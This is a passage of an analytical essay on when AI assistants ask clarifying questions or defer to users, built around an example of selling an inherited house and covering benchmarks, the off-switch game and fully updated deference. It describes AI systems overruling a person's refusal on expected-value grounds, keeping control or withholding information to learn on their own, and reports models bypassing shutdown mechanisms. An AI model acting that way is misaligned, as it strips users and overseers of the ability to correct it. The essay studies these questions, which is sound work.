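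Newer models may explain some of the difference, since Hosseini and colleagues mostly tested models from 2025. But the same model can also ask too much or too little depending on the task, as GPT-OSS 120B did in the two studies. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, it never recognized an undetermined pair of bundles. In an early round of Li and colleagues' work, it asked for clarification or a changed request in both halves of 44 per cent of the pairs about how to combine preferences, though only one half of each pair needed it.

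Mara's message to her assistant looks more like the free-form prompts. She told it to deal with the offer, but didn't list what she had left unsaid or mention that it could ask. Unless its developer's instructions include more guidance, the greater danger for her is probably that the assistant will make assumptions without telling her.

### Asking about the right things

An assistant needs to ask about the things that matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this with 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The AI agent received a request and incomplete records, while a simulated user knew several facts missing from the records. The agent could ask about specific people or things, but general questions such as "any other constraints?" got no useful reply.

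Some of the missing facts changed the best plan, and many of these were paired with a fact that sounded just as important but didn't change it. In one task, vehicle 1 had to return by 10:00 instead of 11:40, which changed the best routes. Vehicle 2 also had to return early, but the best routes already allowed for that. The researchers used an optimization program to calculate how much each fact mattered, so nobody had to judge whether a question was useful.

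They scored each agent's first plan from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody could carry out.

| Model | Questions per task | First plans that could not work | Average loss | Average loss when given all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

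The agents planned much better when they had all the facts, so most of the loss came from facts they failed to find. The three models that asked regularly uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. On one set of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37 per cent of the facts that mattered.

Tang and colleagues also found that ordinary simulated users are more helpful than real people. They had 19 people play the user in 79 sessions. In 43 per cent of their replies to an agent's bad plan, people rejected it or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would fix it. An ordinary simulated user did this only 7 per cent of the time, so the researchers adjusted theirs to reply more like people before testing the four models. An agent that relies on corrections may therefore perform better in a simulation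 than it would with Mara.

### Asking in time

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies how long a question stays useful. It uses 84 task variants whose instructions lack some information, and supplies that information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps the task normally takes. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

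| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas: goal | MCP-Atlas: data source | SWE-Bench Pro: goal | SWE-Bench Pro: data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it 70 per cent of the way through no longer helped. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually. Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. Some of the MCP-Atlas results fit that conclusion, but on SWE-Bench Pro even very late information was better than none. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

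Gulati and colleagues also watched three models in 300 sessions of office work in which the models could ask a simulated user for help. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By their estimates, the models that asked did so too late for questions about the goal. Similarly, Mara's assistant should find out whether she wants to keep the house before it starts negotiating with a tenant, because changing course afterwards, even if possible, may mean breaking a promise.

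### What developers tell their models

Anthropic sensibly advises Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the experiments show two difficulties in following this advice. The ambiguity may not affect the right action, as with resident 1's view of apartments 3 and 1. A model can also miss an ambiguity, as the models did when they compared bundles.

Agents sometimes ask for permission rather than clarification. For example, when one of OpenAI's Dots waits for approval before it requests the television refund, it has already worked out what to do. Li and colleagues' benchmark has no separate category for such requests, and an agent that stopped to confirm a justified action would fail the task. But many people would want a say before an agent uses their account, even if it has correctly predicted their answer. Developers who train models only to avoid unnecessary questions could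 accidentally remove this safeguard.

### Preferences that appear during the task

In most of these tests, the missing preference or fact exists from the start. *ACCORD* (2026) describes a benchmark that also includes preferences meant to form during the conversation. For example, a user who wants running shoes may not know about carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a shoe that has them, and then she realizes she wants them. The agent can't learn this by asking what she wants, so it has to show her relevant options. Other users want something unavailable and will accept an alternative if the agent explains the problem.

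The benchmark has 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. The table shows how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, satisfied each kind of preference, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Unavailable, with an acceptable alternative | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed when the agent mentions something | 0.23 | 0.65 |

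No model satisfied every preference in more than 30 per cent of scenarios. Telling the models to consider their uncertainty before each step made little difference to the stronger ones. Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5 per cent of the travel tasks, down from 95.7 per cent.

These scenarios are closer than the others to Mara's case, since she may not know what the house means to her until she reads her grandmother's letters. But in *ACCORD*, the simulated user's script contains the preferences from the start, with an instruction to reveal them only if the agent mentions the right feature. The preferences therefore don't really form during the conversation, and the user reports them correctly once the agent mentions that feature.

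The other benchmarks make similar assumptions. Li and colleagues' follow-up tests supply the missing comparison when a model asks, and Gulati and colleagues restore the words removed from the instructions. Even the real people in Tang and colleagues' tests read the relevant facts from notes. No user in these tests can make a sincere but wrong prediction about what she will want. The benchmarks therefore measure whether a model can find Fred's diamond, but not whether it can handle uncertainty about what Fred would want after a year of thought.

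### How to test questions about reflection

A test of reflective preferences would need to follow real people over time. Researchers could recruit several hundred people who have two months to make a decision, such as whether to take a job in another city. At the start, each person would share relevant records and answer a fixed set of questions, including what they expect to want in the end. The researchers would then randomly assign people to different ways of reflecting, such as working through a budget with an adviser or spending a week in the new city. Everyone would rate all the options after two months and again after a year.

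The AI would see only the original records. It could choose an option, ask one of the fixed questions or leave the decision open. If it asked, it would receive the answer the person gave at the start, even if that answer later proved wrong. Its score for choosing an option would be the person's later rating of that option, minus a penalty for each question asked. Researchers could test new models on the same data without recruiting more people, although the models could ask only questions people had already answered.

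The researchers could also build matched pairs. Suppose heirs in one group are right 95 per cent of the time when they predict whether they would regret a sale, and heirs in another group are right only 70 per cent of the time. With the credences and utilities in the house example, asking about regret is worth about 1.8 in the first group and nothing in the second. A good assistant would ask only the first group, provided the records let it tell the groups apart. None of the existing benchmarks can test for this, because their users always answer correctly or admit that they don't know.

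Some participants should answer no questions at the start, so researchers can check whether the questions changed people's conclusions. The scoring also has to allow for cases without a single right answer. If similar people reach different conclusions after a week in the city and a week with the budget, and both groups remain content a year later, the AI shouldn't lose points for failing to predict one of those conclusions. It could instead earn points for choosing an option that both groups rate as acceptable, or for recognizing that another question wouldn't settle the matter.

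## When should the AI leave the decision to the person?

When Mara's assistant asks her a clarifying question, it still makes the decision. It can weigh her answer against everything else it knows about her and then do something she didn't suggest. If it defers to her, she makes the decision, and the assistant carries it out even if it expects her to regret it. The difference matters only when the assistant thinks her answer is wrong, which is also when it has the most reason to ignore her.

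### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this choice with a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot can carry out a plan immediately, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's sole aim is to do what is best for her, but only she knows how good the plan would be.

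Let *U* be the plan's value to her, with 0 for switching off. If she allows the plan exactly when *U* is positive, proposing it keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Compared with the better of its other two choices, the robot gains

Δ = min{ P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] }

where E means the average. The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting without her. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad, however confident it is.

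*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game. An assistant called Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel, and thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. There is a 60 per cent chance that Alice would approve, and the hotel's average value in those cases is 30, so proposing it is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she wants the hotel, and proposing it is worth only slightly more than booking without asking (40.5 compared with 40).

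In the house example, keeping the house plays the part of switching off, because that is what happens if the assistant does nothing.

| Value compared with keeping | A (0.55) | B (0.30) | C (0.15) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | +10 | −28 | +4 | −2.3 |
| Rent out | +6 | −3 | +8 | 3.6 |

Selling the house outright is worse on average than keeping it, so if those were the only two choices, the assistant would do nothing and gain 0. If it proposes the sale, and Mara vetoes it exactly when her reflective self would, the house sells under A and C but not under B, which gives an expected value of 0.55 × 10 + 0.15 × 4 = 6.1. Proposing a tenancy has an expected value of 4.5, compared with 3.6 for arranging one without asking her.

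Leaving the decision to the person helps only because her verdict is linked to the plan's value. If lightning switched the assistant off at random, waiting to see whether it struck would never be better than choosing between acting and doing nothing, whichever had the higher expected value.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Mara gives the wrong verdict with probability *e*, whichever candidate is right. Proposing each plan is then worth:

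- Sell: (1 − *e*) × 6.1 − *e* × 8.4 = 6.1 − 14.5*e*
- Rent out: (1 − *e*) × 4.5 − *e* × 0.9 = 4.5 − 5.4*e*

Deferring to her on the sale is worthwhile if she errs less than 42 per cent of the time, because the alternative gains nothing. For the tenancy, her error rate must be below 17 per cent, because renting out is already a good plan under two candidates and a slightly bad one under the third, which gives her more opportunity to make it worse than to improve it.

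A veto over the assistant's preferred plan also gives her only limited control over the decision. If she can instead choose among all three options, and is equally likely to pick either wrong one when she makes a mistake, deferring to her is better than renting out without consulting her as long as her error rate is below 33 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, the person allows the plan with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how erratic she is. If β is 4, Mara almost never approves a sale that B would hate, and proposing the sale is still worth 5.5. But she often misjudges the tenancy, so proposing it is worth 3.5, slightly less than going ahead. This model suits slips of attention, but it is less convincing for predictions about grief or regret, where people can be badly wrong about what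 matters most to them.

When the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from proposing becomes

Δ = σ² × *S* − |μ| × P(correction)

Here *S* is how steeply, on average, her chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and a correction is any case where she overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to defer in proportion to how well her choices follow the plan's value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and whether the toddler pressed a big red off switch would have little to do with how well the car was driving, so the car shouldn't offer one.

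Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a robot with more doubt than its evidence warrants defers more but is less useful, and that this loss of usefulness grows when the robot has more options. Developers therefore can't solve the problem of when a robot should defer by making it as uncertain as possible.

Whether the AI should leave the decision to the person depends on which kinds of mistakes she makes, as well as how many. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and found that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and how reliably the person judges it in each case. The robot does better to propose the plan than to act on it when the expected harm she would prevent by rejecting a bad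 plan is greater than the expected benefit she would block by rejecting a good one.

Suppose Mara is wrong 15 per cent of the time. If she is too agreeable, and her only mistake is to approve half of the bad tenancies, proposing a tenancy to her is worth 4.05. If she is too wary, and her only mistake is to refuse good ones, it is worth 3.54. The assistant should consult her if she is too agreeable and go ahead without her if she is too wary, even though she is equally accurate in both cases.

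Benavoli and colleagues proved similar results for a robot that learns from a person's past choices. If she sometimes errs, deferring is never best for a robot that is certain of her preferences, and it may not be best even for one that is uncertain. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred, while robots that kept a probability distribution over them sometimes did.

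Even a small penalty for communicating weakens the incentive to defer. Benavoli and colleagues found that, with such a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to someone who never errs. They advise people who want to stay in control not to penalize messages. If the penalty for interrupting Mara's film is 0.2, the assistant should propose the tenancy only if she errs less than 13 per cent of the time. If the penalty for waking her is 1, it should never propose it. This is sensible for one tenancy, but a user who complains about every interruption may be teaching her assistant to stop consulting her.

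### Comparing two decision-makers

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an AI should hand a decision to the person when its own expected loss is greater than the person's expected loss plus the burden of asking. The AI's uncertainty alone is not enough reason. Mara may be just as unsure as her assistant about whether she would enjoy being a landlord, so handing her that question gains little. She probably knows much more than it does about her debts, so handing her a question about those would gain more.

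The assistant also needs some way to find out how accurate each of them is. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a related problem in which an AI can send cases to a human expert with limited time. Each case it sends adds to the expert's queue, but the AI learns whether its own answer was right only for the cases it sends. An assistant that became confident enough to stop consulting Mara would also lose one of its main ways of finding out that its confidence was misplaced.

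A person can learn something from the fact that the AI asks her to decide. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to a series of decisions, in which the AI either acts or asks each time. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI and the person each know something that the other doesn't. If the AI asks only in dangerous situations, she can infer from being asked that she is in one, but she can't infer this if it asks every time. Mara would learn more from a message about the house if she weren't also approving forty trivial requests a day.

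### Mistakes by what standard?

The person in the off-switch game knows what the plan is worth to her, so she can misjudge it only by a slip. An assistant that aims at idealized preferences judges Mara's verdict by what she would want after reflecting. She hasn't reflected yet, so her verdict can be wrong even if she is careful and sincere.

Suppose a person's verdict on a tenant matches what she wants tonight 98 per cent of the time, but what she would want after a year of thought only 75 per cent of the time. The assistant should consult her if it measures her accuracy by the first figure, but go ahead without her if it uses the second. A more demanding standard of reflection therefore gives her less say, because her verdicts meet it less often.

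This problem is worse when the assistant is confident. Suppose nobody wants to rent the house, so the only choices are selling and keeping it. The assistant has read years of Mara's emails and now has a credence of 0.97 in A, 0.02 in B and 0.01 in C. It proposes the sale and she refuses. If the assistant thinks she gives the wrong verdict 10 per cent of the time, her refusal raises its credence in B to only 0.16. The expected value of selling is still about 4 points higher than that of keeping, so an assistant that maximizes expected value would sell the house despite her refusal.

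Basing deference on uncertainty has a central difficulty. If a person's choice counts as a mistake whenever it differs from what they would want on reflection, an AI that is confident it knows what they would want will overrule them.

In Neth's example, Rob is 90 per cent sure that Alice wants the hotel, and a 1.2 per cent chance that her answer is misleading is enough for him to book it without deferring. This is consistent with the theorem that free information never makes the expected result worse. The theorem applies when Rob can hear Alice's answer and still choose for himself, whereas deferring means doing what she says. If he could choose after hearing her answer, and there were a 2 per cent chance that it was misleading, his expected value would be 40, the same as booking outright, because he would book whatever she said.

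An AI that focuses on worst cases isn't necessarily more willing to consult people. Neth notes that such an AI may avoid information because it gives extra weight to the risk that the information is misleading. Developers who make an assistant cautious about outcomes, for example by having it judge each option by a low quantile of its possible outcomes, therefore can't assume this also makes it deferential.

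### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that if the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn from those sources, and decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, turns this possibility into a general objection.

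Suppose Mara chooses among all three options and errs 10 per cent of the time. Her assistant could instead keep the decision and search her messages, photographs and bank records until it knows which option is right.

| What the assistant does | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Acts now on its present credences | 6.0 |
| Leaves the decision to Mara | 8.2 |
| Keeps control, learns which candidate is right, then acts | 9.1 |

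If the assistant has only the first two choices, it defers. The third choice is better still, so the assistant has a reason to stay in control even while it is uncertain. Here, that could mean not telling Mara about the offer.

The entry's example is an AI that thinks three possible goals are equally likely to be right and starts to pursue one of them. When it sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, it infers that it has picked the wrong goal, which leaves two. Letting the programmers take over could be the best choice even if they are less capable than the AI, because they know which of the two goals is right, while the AI would have to compromise between them. But if the AI can avoid the shutdown and learn the right goal by watching people, it no longer needs the programmers to take over.

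Arbital's entry argues that developers would defeat the purpose of deference by making the AI believe it can't learn the answer from watching people. The AI defers because it thinks people will act on the correct goal, which makes their behavior evidence it can learn from. If their behavior has nothing to do with the goal, the AI has no reason to let them decide. It then averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves as though it had a single fixed goal, which in the house example means finding a tenant.

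### What if the AI's model is wrong?

If an assistant had correctly learned what Mara would want on reflection, it would give her that, so overruling her would do no harm by this standard. Supporters of the uncertainty approach can therefore reply that the objection applies only to AIs that learn the wrong thing.

That describes the problem fairly but doesn't make it smaller. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. It is uncertain about the color but not about the paperclips, so more data about people would improve its plan without exposing the real mistake. Similarly, Mara's assistant could become certain that she is an A, even though on reflection she would give the house to her cousin, which none of its three candidates includes. Neth also points out that developers turned to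 uncertain AIs because they couldn't write down the right goal, and that writing down the right starting credences is presumably just as hard.

The assistant can partly correct for this by using a record of past errors. Suppose assistants like Mara's have been right only 80 per cent of the time when they were 97 per cent confident in a candidate. The assistant might lower its credence in A to 0.80 and raise its credences in B and C to 0.15 and 0.05. If Mara now refuses the sale, and we still assume she errs 10 per cent of the time, keeping the house is more than 13 points better than selling it, so the assistant accepts her refusal.

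Reading more of Mara's emails wouldn't remove this correction, because the record measures the assistant's method rather than anything about her. The correction is probably the most practical reply to fully updated deference, but it needs data on how often assistants correctly predict what people want after long reflection, and existing benchmarks don't include any. It also protects Mara only while the record is poor, since the same calculation would favour overruling her if assistants turned out to be right 97 per cent of the time.

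### Does a person's authority depend on being right?

A close friend may be better than Mara at predicting whether she would regret selling her house, but that doesn't entitle the friend to sell it or to stop her from selling it. Most people would think this even if the friend had never been wrong about her. On this view, the decision is Mara's because it is her house and her life. She has to be capable of deciding, unlike the toddler in the car, but she doesn't have to be right each time.

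Yudkowsky's rule for everyday life, that a friend's considered refusal settles the matter, suggests leaving the decision to the person, although not all of his reasons apply equally to an AI. Bad guesses and meddling would matter less if the helper were an accurate and well-meaning AI. But he also said that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. That reason doesn't obviously depend on how well the politician understands Fred.

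Yudkowsky didn't extend the rule to every order given to a powerful machine. In his example, a genie warns Fred that his wish is dangerous, Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky denied that giving Fred such a genie would help him. Respecting a person's refusal is usually safer than obeying every order, since a refusal tends to leave things as they are.

Mara's authority to decide matters most when she hasn't yet settled what she wants. If her choice will help settle whether she is an A or a B, there is no fact yet that she could get wrong or the assistant could find in her emails, so the objection from full updating is much weaker. A very good model might still predict her choice, but if the assistant acts on that prediction, she never makes the decision.

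Benavoli and colleagues describe a formal way to put an instruction above accuracy. They give a shutdown command lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An option that ignores the command, however much good it would do, ranks below every option that obeys it. They cite tests in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

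An ordinary penalty for disobedience is weaker than lexical priority. If the assistant lost 5 points for overruling Mara, it would obey her when it expected to gain 4 by selling, but overrule her when it expected to gain 6. If her refusal had lexical priority, no expected gain would be large enough for the assistant to overrule her.

This protects Mara once she has refused, but an assistant that expects her to refuse has an incentive to act before she can. Researchers who study shutdown therefore also require that an AI not try to cause or prevent the pressing of its shutdown button. Similarly, Mara's assistant must show her the offer while she can still turn it down, and must not choose which papers to show her in order to steer her answer. Developers also have to decide whose instructions the assistant should follow, because one that obeys every message from Mara's phone would obey anyone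 who stole it.

### Keeping options open

When reflection could lead to several places, an AI may be able to avoid choosing between them. Yudkowsky wrote that where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, an AI should leave options open and wait. He later said that where reflection might settle in any of several places, which he called "attractors", the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open, not try to decide itself". A satisficing option is good enough but not necessarily the best.

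Yudkowsky also wanted an AI to require more certainty for "do this" than for "don't". Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will greatly value cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this was a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He thought that uncertainty about what we would want (spread) and difficulty explaining it to our present selves (distance) should weaken a recommendation much faster than they weaken a warning.

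For Mara, A's advice to sell is a recommendation and B's horror at a sale is a warning. Under this rule, a 0.30 credence in B could block the sale even if A's gain were large enough to give selling the highest expected value. Expected value already counts B's regret, so the rule adds protection against losses the assistant may have underestimated, and it is most useful when the model behind the estimates is poor.

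When the spread and muddle were too great for a young AI to go on, Yudkowsky wanted it to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that it failed "visibly and safely". Mara's assistant has no reason to call a programmer about a house, but it could call Mara or someone she has named for such cases. If that person is her sister, though, the sister may have wishes of her own.

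He was writing about an AI that acts for the whole of humanity, so his advice needs some adapting to one person's email. Later in the same essay, he demoted part of that advice, his rules about how much agreement an AI needs before it exerts influence, because they could make it too hard to replace a bad initial design. Keeping options open has a similar drawback for Mara, who could pay for a house's upkeep for years because her assistant never let anything become final.

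Even so, irreversible choices justify more deference than the off-switch game suggests. In an example Neth takes from Russell, an AI is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange, and it goes ahead without asking. If it has misjudged what people want, nobody can correct the mistake. Lin and colleagues note that handing over a decision is most useful before an irreversible step, so even an accurate warning is much less useful afterwards.

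### When waiting is also a choice

Suppose Mara is asleep on a plane without wifi, and the offer to buy expires before she lands. If the assistant lets it lapse, she can still choose tomorrow between renting out and keeping. The expected result is 6.9 if she chooses as her reflective self would, and 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 if she always picks the wrong one of the two. Selling tonight is worth 0.1, so letting the offer lapse and leaving the remaining choice to her is better however often she errs.

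Yudkowsky's advice works well here, although letting the offer lapse isn't fully reversible either. There is a 55 per cent chance that Mara is an A, in which case she would lose her best option if the offer lapsed. The assistant could reduce that loss by accepting on the condition that she can cancel within two days, so that the sale is no longer irreversible. If she then chose correctly among all three options, the expected result would be 9.1. That is 2.2 more than letting the offer lapse, minus whatever the buyer wants in return for agreeing to the condition.

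The advice fails when doing nothing would also be a disaster. Suppose Mara has fallen behind on a loan, and the bank will take the house next week unless she accepts this offer. Selling is still worth 10, −20 and 4 under candidates A, B and C. Refusing is now worth −15 under A and C, because she would lose both the house and the money, and −10 under B, because she would at least not have sold the house herself.

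- Sell: 0.1
- Refuse: 0.55 × (−15) + 0.30 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−15) = −13.5

Under a strict rule that B's warning outweighs A's recommendation, the assistant would refuse to sell, losing 13.6 points on average. Calling one a warning and the other a recommendation doesn't settle the choice, because A could also warn against letting the bank take the house. Suspending itself or shutting down would have the same effect as refusing. Neither selling nor refusing leaves the matter open, so the assistant has to compare the results directly, and selling is clearly better. Mara also told it to deal with the offer, which gives it some authority to act while she can't. It should still try to get a right to cancel the sale or buy the house back, and tell her what it did as soon as she lands.

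The assistant knew about her flight and the deadline, so it should have asked her before she boarded what to do if it couldn't reach her. Her answer would carry much of the authority of a decision made tonight. But if she said "never sell without me" before either of them knew about the bank, that instruction carries less weight than a considered refusal, because she hadn't yet heard the argument for selling.
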